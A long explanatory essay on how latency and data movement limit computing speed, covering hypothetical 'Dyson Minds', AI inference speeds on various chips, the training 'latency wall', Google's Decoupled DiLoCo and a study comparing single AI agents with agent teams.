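A large computer does not have to keep all its parts synchronized. To deal with the delay problem, Sandberg proposed a hierarchy in which small groups of processors work at full speed and exchange results with distant groups only occasionally. The human brain already works this way to some extent, with fast, low-level systems handling most perception and movement and slower ones intervening when necessary. In his later essay, he added that a civilization organized like this could find that the outside universe moved at a convenient pace, even though it would seem frozen to each of the civilization's fast members.

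About 25 people from astronomy, engineering, AI and philosophy took up the same idea at an MIT workshop in June 2025, described in *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026). They discussed how to look for "Dyson Minds", hypothetical artificial intelligences made of swarms of computers powered by the hot gas around giant black holes. Signals between the parts of such a swarm would take about ten minutes around a star like the Sun, and days to years around a giant black hole. Moving the computers closer together would shorten the delay but reduce the power they could collect. The participants thought delay might matter more than power in determining whether a swarm could act as one mind.

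Their solution was to do as much work as possible locally and combine results rarely. Fast controllers would run each neighbourhood, slower coordinators would link the neighbourhoods, and a still slower layer would set goals for the whole. This suits methods such as evolutionary search, in which each region tries its own solutions and only occasionally swaps the best ones with other regions.

For very large amounts of data, the swarm might do better to ship storage devices than to send signals, although the data would take much longer to arrive. Curtis and colleagues gave the example of a swarm with a radius of about three light years around a black hole of ten million solar masses. A courier would take about 30,000 years to complete an orbit, yet it would match a channel of a few gigabits per second if it carried about a zettabyte, or 10^21 bytes. To match a thousand such channels side by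 side, it would have to carry a thousand times as much.

The hierarchy does not remove the delay for decisions that need the whole system's knowledge. Takahashi considered an agent that places copies of itself around the world to try to react quickly everywhere. If the link between two copies fails, each must either stop answering or risk giving answers that conflict. The copies can often avoid this by waiting, or they can guess what the others will do, but waiting gives up the quick reaction they were meant to provide. He concluded that the speed of light limits how much computing power can contribute to any decision with a deadline, however many copies there are.

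The workshop left open whether a swarm of this kind would be one mind or a community of many. Some participants thought a single mind might have no upper size limit, as long as its organization could adapt to ever longer delays. Others expected something closer to an ecosystem of local minds that sometimes cooperate and sometimes compete. Nobody at the workshop tested either view with a simulation. The answer depends heavily on how often the parts of a mind need to communicate, which physics does not determine.

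## How fast AI models run today and what holds them back

Physics may allow a machine to think a million times faster than a person, but today's AI systems run nowhere near that speed. What slows them most is fetching numbers from memory and combining the work of many chips. People who expect AI to reach that speed often argue from the fact that transistors, the tiny switches in a chip, change state far faster than brain cells do, but that comparison leaves out these delays.

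### Transistors and neurons

In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI on existing hardware could think 10,000 times faster than people. They point out that transistors switch billions of times per second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times per second. To leave a wide margin, they assume that a chip needs 1,000 switches in a row to do the work of one neural spike, the brief electrical pulse a neuron sends when it fires. At a billion switches per second, the chip could do the work of a million spikes per second, one after another, which is 10,000 times a neuron's rate.

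Yudkowsky and Soares claim this is possible in principle, with circuits built only to do a brain's work. The 1,000 switches cover only passing a spike, not the calculation that determines whether a neuron fires. Nobody knows how many transistors that calculation takes, but they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand switches in a row, because biology tends to do things in parallel.

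Transistors have ample time to switch, but no time for anything else. A transistor can do useful work a billion times per second only if its next input is always ready, and in the machines that run AI models, the input usually isn't ready.

### Erdil's objection

Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, called this kind of comparison sloppy more than a year before the book came out. Most AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which tick about a billion times per second, but Erdil argued that nothing useful finishes in one tick. On Nvidia's A100 chip, reading from the nearest on-chip memory takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next level takes 200 to 350. Even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. To keep the chip reasonably busy, each multiplication has to be large enough to last about 100 microseconds.

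Erdil took a typical language model to have about 100 layers, each with at least two matrix multiplications that must happen in order:

100 layers × 2 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token

At 20 milliseconds per token, a model writes 50 tokens per second. Erdil described this as not far from human reading speed, but it is about 37 words per second, roughly nine times as fast as most people read. The chip can serve many users at once, which raises its throughput but doesn't get any single user an answer sooner.

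He preferred to compare total computation. By his figures, the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 arithmetic operations per second on 20 watts, roughly what Nvidia's H100 chip does on 700 watts. One pass through a leading model then took 10^11 to 10^12 operations, so a computer matching the brain's rate could in principle have run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. He saw no meaningful sense in which AI models of the time thought faster than people.

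The 100 microseconds per multiplication is the weakest assumption in the estimate, because it applies when the chip works efficiently. Multiplications can run faster if most of the chip sits idle. At 4.5 microseconds each, the same 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, which allows about 1,100 tokens per second.

### Replies about dedicated hardware

In the comments on the post, an engineer who works on AI chips argued that the brain gets its speed from having separate hardware for every connection, and that a machine could be built the same way. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion weights. Giving each weight its own multiplier would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. The engineer estimated that such a machine could run one to two million times faster than the brain's circuits.

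Erdil replied that the speed of light would limit how fast it could run. A chip with 10^15 multipliers would cover about two square kilometres, and a signal can cross a kilometre only about 300,000 times per second. The engineer answered that people would build it from small groups of chips, not as one chip with one clock. Each group would compute one layer and pass the result to the next group through optical links.

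For a model the size of GPT-3, the engineer has the stronger argument, because Erdil's figure of two square kilometres is for a machine with thousands of times as many multipliers. GPT-3's multipliers would cover about 300 square metres. If each of its 96 layers had its own square of silicon, a signal passing through all of them would travel about 170 metres, which takes light 0.6 microseconds. If distance were the only limit, the machine could produce more than a million tokens per second. The engineer still expected nobody to build it, because slower chips shared by many users earn more money.

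Others disputed what "faster" should mean. One commenter calculated that a model writing 50 tokens per second produces about 18,000 lines of code per hour, at least a hundred times what a programmer types. Erdil answered that such comparisons ignore quality, and that by the same logic a calculator thinks faster than GPT-4. Another commenter proposed timing people and machines on the hardest tasks both can do, and estimated that the models of early 2024 were 10 to 100 times faster. That is a fairer test than counting ticks or tokens, but it can't be used for tasks that only one of them can do.

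### How a model writes one token

A language model processes the user's whole input at once but writes its answer one token at a time. Once the input is processed, the last layer gives a score to every token in the model's vocabulary. The software picks one, usually one of the highest-scoring, and adds it to the text. The new token then goes through all the layers in turn to produce scores for the next one.

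Each layer processes the new token in two stages. In the first, called attention, the model compares the token with stored data about every earlier token and adds the relevant information. Because of this stored data, called the KV cache, the model does not need to process the whole text again for each new token. The second, called the feed-forward stage, transforms the result and passes it to the next layer.

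The chips running the model have four jobs for every token. They read the weights from separate memory, because a large model's weights do not fit in the small, fast memory on the processor itself. They read the notes, which grow with the length of the text, and then do the arithmetic. Finally, because a large model needs many chips, each computing part of every layer, the chips must exchange and add up their partial results several times per layer before any of them can go on.

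### Where the time goes

Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, turned this description into a formula. The four researchers, who work at the chip company NVIDIA, called their model LIMINAL. It ignores the details of particular chips and asks only how fast they calculate, how fast they read memory and how long they take to synchronize:

time per token = the longer of (reading time, arithmetic time) + synchronization time

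A chip can calculate with one batch of weights while it reads the next, so only the longer of those two times counts toward the total. Synchronization adds to the total because the chips are idle until it finishes. Davies and colleagues assumed three synchronizations per layer, each lasting 200 nanoseconds for a group of fewer than 16 chips and 1.5 microseconds for a larger one.

Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion weights and 126 layers. The table uses it to compare the parts of generating one token for one user, assuming 128 chips of a kind common in 2025 and one byte per weight.

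| Part of the work | Calculation | Time in microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | 405 gigabytes at 512 terabytes per second | 790 |
| Arithmetic | 810 billion operations at 288 quadrillion per second | 3 |
| Synchronizing the chips | 126 layers × 3 × 1.5 microseconds | 570 |

The total is about 1.36 milliseconds per token, close to the study's own result of 776 tokens per second. The multipliers would be idle for more than 99% of that time, so chips that only did arithmetic faster would make no noticeable difference to this user.

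More chips help by sharing the reading, but they don't shorten synchronization. Going from 8 chips to 128 made the 405-billion-weight model nine times faster in the study, but a smaller 70-billion-weight model only about four times faster. Synchronization takes up a larger share of the smaller model's time, so Amdahl's law limits its speedup sooner. Synchronization also limits the gain from better memory. Memory that reads 7.5 times as fast would cut the 790 microseconds of reading to about 105, but the user would get only about twice as many tokens per second.

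Davies and colleagues concluded that hardware available soon could give one user 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second, even with long texts, but that 10,000 would require new algorithms. That speed allows 100 microseconds per token. Llama's 378 synchronizations would take 76 of them even at 200 nanoseconds each, a speed they assumed only for small groups of chips. The 128 chips would then have 24 microseconds to read 405 gigabytes, which would require more than thirty times their present memory speed. Some chips keep all their memory on the processor and come close to that memory speed, but in the study's version each holds only half a gigabyte, so this model would need about 800 of them.

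The formula leaves out software delays, and real synchronization can take far longer than 1.5 microseconds. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* reports that standard software on a machine with eight H100 chips needs at least 30 microseconds, even to combine a single byte. With 378 such delays per token, a model could not exceed about 90 tokens per second. Epoch AI found that without these fixed delays, providers could keep quadrupling speed for every doubling of the cost per token by using more chips.

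The algorithmic changes Davies and colleagues had in mind were smaller models, shorter texts, and ways to write several tokens at once. Speculative decoding, a method of the last kind, is already common. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, just as it reads its input, and keeps those before the first wrong one. The large model can then produce several tokens with one reading of the weights and one set of synchronizations. Epoch AI found that this can double the speed of a large model without raising the cost or lowering the quality.

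### Why most users get about 50 tokens per second

Companies could serve their models faster than they usually do, but a chip that works for one user wastes most of its capacity. A typical GPU can do about 300 low-precision multiplications in the time it takes to read one weight, according to a 2026 lecture by Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX (Solmaz, 2026, *Write-up of Reiner Pope's Lecture*). If 300 users share the chip, each weight it reads serves all of them, and the multipliers stay busy. Pope calculated that serving a single user can cost up to a thousand times as much per token as serving many users together.

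He compared the service to trains that leave every 20 milliseconds. Requests that are ready get on, and one that just misses a train waits for the next. The interval is about 20 milliseconds because providers fill each chip's memory with weights and users' notes, and the chip reads through all of it once per token. This takes about 24 milliseconds on an H100 and about 15 on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. Erdil's estimate is nearly the same, though for a different reason, and ordinary service still runs at about this speed. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a 2026 report on the launch of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, lists the model's speed as 52.8 tokens per second, or about 19 milliseconds per token.

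Customers can now pay for more speed. When Anthropic introduced its "fast mode" in early 2026, it charged up to six times the standard rate for output about 2.5 times as fast, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. The model is the same, and Pope thought the main difference was that fewer users share each batch. For one Nvidia configuration, SemiAnalysis' *Ultra High Interactivity on NVIDIA* reports that raising each user's speed about tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second, cut the chip's total output to about a thirtieth, from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200.

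The premium has since fallen. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists fast mode for that newer model at $80 per million output tokens, against $40 at standard speed, for the same 2.5-fold gain in speed. Prices also depend on competition and demand, so the lower premium does not prove that the extra speed now costs a third as much to provide.

Anthropic's developer guide *Fast mode* adds that the gain applies mainly to writing, not to the wait for the first token. If writing takes 60% of the time in a programming task, and reading files and running tests take the rest, fast mode makes the whole task only about 1.6 times faster.

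### Hardware built for speed

The start-up Taalas took dedicated hardware furthest. Its HC1 chip has Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model built into its circuits. The chip combines storage and calculation, so it never fetches the weights from separate memory. *The path to ubiquitous AI*, by Taalas co-founder Ljubisa Bajic, reports 17,000 tokens per second for one user. Journalists who tried the company's chatbot got almost 16,000, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. The same article lists 230 tokens per second for this model on Nvidia's H200 chip, and between 609 and 1,936 on systems from three companies that specialize in fast inference.

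At 17,000 tokens per second, each token takes about 59 microseconds, less than Erdil allowed for a single matrix multiplication. But the model is small and dates from 2024. This fits the analysis by Davies and colleagues, who had named smaller models as one way to exceed 10,000 tokens per second. Taalas also reduced the weights to three or six bits each, which Bajic admits lowered the quality of the answers. The chip can run only this model, with small adjustments. Bajic says the company needs two months to turn a new model into a chip, a long time in a field where companies replace their leading models several times a year.

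It is hard to predict how well the approach will work for large models. A model with 405 billion weights would need about 50 chips at the HC1's density. If each of its 126 layers took as long as one of the small model's 32, it would generate a token in about 230 microseconds, or roughly 4,300 tokens per second. Its larger layers would probably take somewhat longer. Taalas planned to put a leading model on its second-generation chip by the winter of 2026, and in August AMD (2026) agreed to buy the company.

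Less specialized hardware has also become much faster. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is designed to run language models and can load different ones. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports 1.43 milliseconds per token, or 700 tokens per second, on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with about 670 billion weights. The best comparison system took 5.9 milliseconds. SemiAnalysis also reported over 700 tokens per second for a single user, without speculative decoding. Dividing the 1.43 milliseconds among the model's 61 layers, with two multiplications per layer, leaves about 12 microseconds per multiplication.

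*Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a new service that runs OpenAI's large model GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, 14 times its standard speed. The service uses Cerebras chips, each the size of a whole silicon wafer, which keep a large amount of fast memory next to the processors.

The table compares these speeds with human speech at 150 words (about 200 tokens) per minute. The speed for GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller OpenAI model for programming, comes from an OpenAI employee quoted by Willison (2026).

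| Model and hardware or service | Tokens per second for one user | Multiple of human speech |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, standard | 53 | 16 |
| DeepSeek R1 on Jalapeño | 700 | 210 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | up to 225 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,200 | over 360 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on the HC1 | 17,000 | 5,100 |

Even the HC1 writes only about 5,000 times faster than a person speaks, which is half of a 10,000-fold speedup. Speech is also only a rough measure of how fast people think.

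### What is left of Erdil's estimate

Improved hardware has made two parts of Erdil's argument out of date. The 20 milliseconds per token turned out to be typical of efficient service, and systems now run models of around a trillion weights about 14 times faster. A useful multiplication can also take less than 100 microseconds. His claim that AI models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense also looks doubtful for tasks that both can do well, since models now often take minutes or hours to finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day.

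His central point still holds, because clock rate remains a poor guide to a model's speed. The clock rates of AI chips have changed little since 2024, so the speed gains came from spreading models over more chips, moving data less and synchronizing faster. A chip that runs at one billion ticks per second and writes 700 tokens per second goes through about 1.4 million ticks per token. The 10,000-fold figure from Yudkowsky and Soares therefore describes what transistors might do in a machine designed around them, not how fast anyone can run a leading model today.

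### How much of the delay is due to light

Suppose a model needs 200 synchronizations per token, and its chips fill a rack two metres tall. In each synchronization, a signal travels the length of the rack and back, which is four metres. Light covers that distance in about 13 nanoseconds, so 200 round trips take about 2.7 microseconds. Signals in cables travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the same trips take about 4 microseconds.

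Light's travel time therefore accounts for about 0.013% of the time per token at standard speed, and about 0.2% on Jalapeño. Even in the fast 1.5-microsecond synchronizations that Davies and colleagues assumed, it takes up less than 1% of the time. The electronics that send, switch, receive and add up the data take up the rest. If light's travel time were the only delay, a model in one rack could write about 370,000 tokens per second.

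The arithmetic would not have to be much slower. A commenter on Erdil's post noted that matrix multiplication needs few sequential steps, given enough parallel hardware. All the multiplications can happen at once, and adding up 10,000 results in pairs takes 14 rounds. For 200 matrix multiplications, that makes about 3,000 sequential steps, or 3 microseconds at a billion steps per second. Light and arithmetic together would take about 6 microseconds per token, less than a two-hundredth of the time Jalapeño takes.

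Distance would matter much sooner for a model spread across a building. Over 200 metres, the same 200 round trips would take about 270 microseconds and limit the model to fewer than 4,000 tokens per second. Companies that want fast answers therefore keep the chips that work on each token as close together as they can.

### Larger models are slower

Making a model smaller makes it faster but usually less capable. Cerebras' announcement *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) presented this as a choice that AI developers had always faced. Epoch AI found that when models use all their weights for every token, speed falls roughly with the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times as large runs at about half the speed. The LIMINAL results fit this fairly well. Llama 405B has 5.8 times as many weights as the 70-billion-weight version, so by this rule it should be 2.4 times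 slower. With 128 chips, it was 2.7 times slower.

In ten seconds, a user could therefore get about 7,000 tokens from a large model on Jalapeño or 170,000 from the small one on Taalas's chip. The small model could try dozens of approaches in that time, but this helps only if one of them works and there is a way to tell which one. How much a model gains from writing more before it answers varies greatly between kinds of task.

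A "mixture of experts" model weakens the link between size and speed by dividing many of its weights into groups, called experts, and using only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights but uses 49 billion per token and runs at 78 tokens per second, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*. On Jalapeño, Kimi K2.5, a mixture of experts model with a trillion weights, ran almost exactly as fast as DeepSeek R1, which has a third fewer weights.

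But these models need more communication, because in every layer any chip may have to send a token to experts on any other chip and collect the results. Pope noted that links between racks are typically about eight times slower than links inside one, so each layer's experts need to fit in a single rack. Larger racks would hold more experts, but twice as many chips in the same space need twice as many cables, and engineers are running out of room for them.

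## Training one model across many machines, and splitting work among many agents

A rack of chips is enough to answer a user, but training a large model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 GPUs over roughly two months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. The first Transformer, the 2017 design behind most language models, was trained on 8 GPUs in 12 hours. Training a much larger model without waiting years requires more chips, all working on the same weights.

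### Why the chips have to agree

A model trains on text in batches, which can contain millions of tokens. The chips run a batch through the layers, measure the errors, and work backwards from the last layer to the first to calculate how each weight contributed to those errors. The result is the gradient, a list with one suggested change for each weight. Each chip processes only part of the batch, so the chips average their gradients, change the weights, and start the next batch from identical copies. Without the averaging, the copies would drift apart into thousands of poorly trained models.

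The updates must also run in order, because each gradient depends on the weights that the previous update produced. Engineers can still divide the work within each update among machines.

They divide it in four ways:

| Method | What the chips share out | When they exchange results |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The text in the batch | Once per update |
| Pipeline parallelism | The layers | Whenever text moves to the next group of layers |
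| Tensor parallelism | The weights within each layer | After every one or two matrix multiplications |
| Expert parallelism | The experts in a mixture-of-experts model | In every layer |

Pipeline parallelism works like an assembly line. If eight groups of chips each hold an eighth of the layers and the batch goes through in one piece, seven groups are idle at any moment. Cutting the batch into 32 pieces reduces the share of time each group is idle to 7/(7 + 32), or about 18%, and newer schedules fill those gaps with work that can wait. Tensor parallelism needs the most frequent communication, so engineers usually confine it to chips joined by the fastest links.

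Large training runs combine several ways of splitting the work. Training Falcon-180B used 4,096 GPUs in 64 groups, with each group processing different data. Each group split the model into 8 pipeline stages, and each stage ran on 8 GPUs. Combining the methods limits communication because the communication each one needs grows with its own number of parts, while the total number of GPUs is the product of all three numbers.

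Splitting the work among too many chips makes each one less efficient. Multiplying two square tables with d rows takes about 2d³ operations but only about 3d² reads and writes. If each chip gets tables half as wide, its arithmetic falls to an eighth but its data movement only to a quarter. As the tables keep shrinking, the chip eventually spends most of its time moving data. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates that this would start to slow a three-month run at about 10^28 operations. Epoch AI, where Erdil worked, put the figure at 2 × 10^28. A company can go past this point by buying more chips and accepting that each does less. In the more favourable of the paper's typical cases, sixteen times as many chips would each run at half the efficiency and together do eight times the work.

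### The latency wall

Delay sets a harder limit, which Epoch AI calls the latency wall. Its derivation starts from a rule of thumb known as the Chinchilla law, that a model with N weights makes the best use of computing power if it trains on about 20N tokens. With B tokens in each batch, training takes 20N/B updates. If the whole run may last t_train, each update can take at most

t_train × B / (20N)

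Each update passes through every layer twice, once forwards and once backwards. Epoch AI counts two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction, and each one takes at least t_latency, however small the piece of work on each chip. A model with n_layer layers therefore needs at least

4 × n_layer × t_latency

for every update. The run can finish on time only if the second quantity is no larger than the first, which means that

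N ≤ (t_train × B) / (80 × n_layer × t_latency)

Epoch AI assumed a three-month run (7.9 million seconds), batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds. That gives a limit of about 365 trillion weights, which it rounded to 400 trillion. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a model with N weights trained on 20N tokens needs 6 × N × 20N operations, or about 2 × 10^31 at the limit. The chips would make 1.8 billion updates in a row, each taking 4.3 milliseconds. By Amdahl's law, adding more chips could not shorten the run.

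Most of the 9-microsecond delay comes from equipment and software. Even the smallest matrix multiplication takes 4.5 microseconds on an A100, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubled that figure to allow for the network. Light crosses 100 metres of optical fibre in about half a microsecond, one-eighteenth of the total. Better equipment could therefore help a great deal, since a tenfold cut in delay allows ten times as many weights and a hundred times as much computation. But Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought 0.9 microseconds was probably near the minimum for anything like present technology, because it is only several times as long as reading a number from memory.

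Distance matters more at the end of each update, when the whole cluster averages its gradients. Light in fibre travels about 860 kilometres in 4.3 milliseconds, so two sites that exchanged gradients after every update could be at most 430 kilometres apart, even if they spent no time on anything else.

The wall's position is uncertain. In a separate analysis of what might limit training by 2030, Epoch AI placed it between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 operations. It assumed longer delays between servers, runs of up to nine months, and batches of 60 million tokens, the size rumoured for OpenAI's GPT-4.

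### How close training has come

When Epoch AI published its estimate in 2024, the largest known training run had used about 5 × 10^25 operations. The largest it has listed since is xAI's Grok 4, which it puts at about 5 × 10^26. Companies rarely publish these figures, so larger runs may exist. A run would have to be 40 times larger than Grok 4's before chips started to waste time on data movement, and 40,000 times larger to reach the latency wall. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, they would reach the first limit a little over two years after Grok 4 and the second after six to seven years.

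New data centres are approaching the efficiency limit. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's site in Atlanta could do about 70 training runs the size of GPT-4's in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's took. That is about 1.4 × 10^27 operations, if GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25. Lee expected another Microsoft site, in Wisconsin, to be able to do over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. Three months at that rate would be about two-thirds of the 2 × 10^28 limit.

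The power supply would limit a training run long before the latency wall did. Finishing 2 × 10^31 operations in three months would take at least 1.3 billion H100 chips. Epoch AI allows 1,700 watts per chip, including networking and cooling, so they would need about 2,100 gigawatts, well above the 1,200 gigawatts of all the power stations in the United States. More efficient chips would need less power, but Epoch AI still expected power, and then chip supply, to limit training before latency did.

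The formula also gives the number of tokens a model can train on in the available time, regardless of the model's size. With Epoch AI's values, this is about 7 quadrillion, towards the upper end of the 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens of usable data that Epoch AI expects to exist by 2030.

### Larger batches and shallower models

The inequality shows how to move the wall. Doubling the batch halves the number of updates, but a larger batch helps only up to a point. A gradient from a few tokens is a noisy estimate, like an opinion poll of a few people, and more tokens make it more accurate. Once it is accurate enough, extra tokens add little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used a formula from McCandlish and colleagues (2018), in which an update with batch size b reduces the error by

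ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + b_noise / b)

where ΔL_max is the gain from an infinitely large batch and b_noise measures how noisy the gradients are. A batch of size b_noise gets half the maximum gain, and one ten times as large gets 91%. Ten times the computation therefore buys less than twice the progress.

Better models can use larger batches because their remaining errors are small and it takes more text to tell how to correct them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the useful batch size grows with the cube root of the number of weights. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that it grows faster, roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens. Epoch AI calculated that this faster growth would raise the efficiency limit at least a hundredfold, to about 3 × 10^30 operations.

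Fewer layers would also shorten each update. Models usually get deeper as they grow, which roughly cancels the gain from larger batches. If models could grow wider without getting deeper, the limit would move by many orders of magnitude, but very little published research shows how much quality they would lose. In some experiments, researchers removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with only a small loss in quality, but that does not prove that a model could learn as well without those layers from the start.

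Companies could also train for longer. Extending a run from three months to nine would raise the maximum possible computation ninefold. But Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense, because better chips and algorithms would arrive in the meantime. It also estimates that the largest runs will reach this length around 2027.

### Synchronizing rarely

The remaining approach is to let parts of the system work separately for a while. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, divides the chips into groups called learners, which may be in different data centres. Each learner starts from the same weights, trains separately on its own text for a fixed number of updates, and then sends the total change in its weights. The system averages these changes and uses the result as a gradient, with momentum from earlier rounds, to update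 the shared weights. This works much better than averaging the weights directly. Every learner then continues from the new weights.

If the learners synchronize every 24 updates, they send 24 times less data. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, cuts the weights into fragments and synchronizes them at different times, so the network never carries the whole model at once. The learners also keep training while the data travels. But they still have to synchronize on the same schedule, so one slow or broken learner delays the rest.

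Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. A central program, the syncer, collects fragments from whichever learners are ready. It can proceed with only one, but normally waits briefly for others. Learners that have processed more text since the last exchange count for more. A learner that breaks down can copy the current weights from another when it returns.

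The learners' changes point in almost unrelated directions, so their average is shorter than the individual changes. If M changes are equally long, the average is shorter by a factor of about √M. With 16 learners, each round would move the weights only a quarter as far as a single learner's change would. The researchers solved this by averaging the lengths and the directions separately.

They tested the system on versions of Google's Gemma 4 models with up to 9 billion weights. They also simulated failures in a very large cluster, with each chip failing once a year. With 1.2 million chips, that means one failure every 26 seconds. The table shows the share of the cluster's time spent on useful training. "Elastic" means that a conventional system can drop the broken chips and continue with the rest after a short pause.

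| Simulated chips | Conventional | Conventional, elastic | Eight decoupled learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

The company's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares the 88% with the 27%. The elastic system's 58% is the fairer comparison, since Google already uses that method. The announcement also gives the bandwidth needed across eight data centres as 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training. Both comparisons come from simulations.

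Douillard, Rush and colleagues also did a real run, training a model with 12 billion weights on eight learners in four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The learners worked about as fast as eight in one building. Conventional training over the same connections was more than 10 to 20 times slower, but the team called this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a conventional run across several sites would reserve much more bandwidth.

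### What rare synchronization gives up

The learners no longer share identical weights, and the result depends on which of them reports first. Two runs with the same data can therefore end differently, which makes faults harder to trace. The researchers record the order of events so that they can replay a run exactly.

Some quality can also be lost. After training on only 26 billion tokens, a model with 2 billion weights averaged 54.4% on text tests with Decoupled DiLoCo, against 55.1% with conventional training. After 1.3 trillion tokens, Decoupled DiLoCo was slightly ahead, at 64.9% against 64.5%. A larger model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo, then trained further as an assistant, did worse than its conventionally trained counterpart on a knowledge test (18.6% against 21.4%) but better on mathematics (35.4% against 23.8%). These mixed results suggest no large loss at this scale, though leading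 models are many times larger.

In a test that mixed two generations of chips, the slowest learners were 18% behind the fastest. Waiting for all eight learners kept the chips busy only 84% of the time. With no waiting, the chips were always busy, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6% to 25.7%. A short grace period restored the score to 37.0% and still kept every chip busy.

DiLoCo removes the delay between sites, so a company can use chips and power from distant places in a single training run. It does not remove the latency wall, because inside each learner the text still has to pass through the layers in order and the updates still have to happen one after another.

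### Many agents or one fast mind

Copies of a model can train separately for a while because averaging their weights combines what each has learned. AI agents are models that work through a task in repeated rounds and use tools such as web search. Agents can also work in teams, but they can usually share only messages. Whether such a team can replace one faster agent is directly relevant to Bostrom's idea of a collective superintelligence.

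*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first kind of team, the agents worked independently and a program joined their answers together. In the second, a lead agent assigned the work and checked it. In the third, the agents debated as equals, and the fourth combined a leader with some direct discussion. The table shows the average share of tasks a single agent completed, and how much better or worse the teams did relative to that.

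| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work with many tools | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game *Minecraft* | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Across all the tests, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average. The financial tasks divided well. One agent could read news and regulations, another company filings, and a third could study the business's operations, while a single agent had to go through these sources in turn and explored each less thoroughly. The *Minecraft* tasks were chains of steps. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned separate agents to research the recipe, check the supplies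 and craft the wall, although only the crafting needed its own agent. Messages between the agents used up much of the budget, and each agent knew only part of the situation.

The researchers gave teams and single agents the same total budget, so a single agent could take more turns than any one member of a team. This resembles comparing several slow minds with one mind fast enough to do all their thinking. But the scores measure how well each did with a given amount of thinking, not how soon it finished. If the single agent can't run any faster, a team could still finish sooner on work that divides well.

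Kim and colleagues also proposed that teams stop helping once a single agent completes about 45% of the tasks. This rule fits the software and *Minecraft* results but not the small gain in office work, and teams gained almost nothing on command-line tasks although single agents completed only 34% of them. The statistical evidence for the rule weakened when the researchers accounted for the tendency of results from the same set of tasks to be similar. Their full model explained only about 37% of the variation in new results, although it picked the best arrangement in 87% of cases.

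Errors spread most in teams whose members never checked one another. The researchers estimated from records of the agents' work that these teams multiplied errors 17-fold, and teams with a leader about fourfold. But in the final results, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

Communication also took more turns as teams grew. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, a team with a leader about 28, and a team with both a leader and direct discussion about 44. By the researchers' fitted curve, doubling a team's size roughly triples its turns, so ten agents, one more than the largest team tested, would need about 157. The most capable models tested were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since surpassed.

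The study suggests that agents might one day exchange their internal numbers directly instead of writing messages. A team would then be more like a single model spread over several machines, and delays between those machines would limit it in the same way.

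## How long it takes to make sense of large data

A team of agents can read a large set of documents faster than one agent, but their findings still have to be combined. Any reader, whether a person, a program or a team, has to move the data to where it can be processed, relate its parts to one another, and draw correct conclusions from them. Faster hardware speeds up some of these steps much more than others.

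### Moving the data

The minimum time for reading data is its size divided by the bandwidth. In The New York Times, Zimmer (2024) gave the download speed of a typical American home as about 262 million bits per second. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so it takes about eight and a half hours to arrive at that speed. A faster processor at the receiving end would not shorten the download, but a thousand such connections, each carrying a thousandth of the data, would finish in about 31 seconds.

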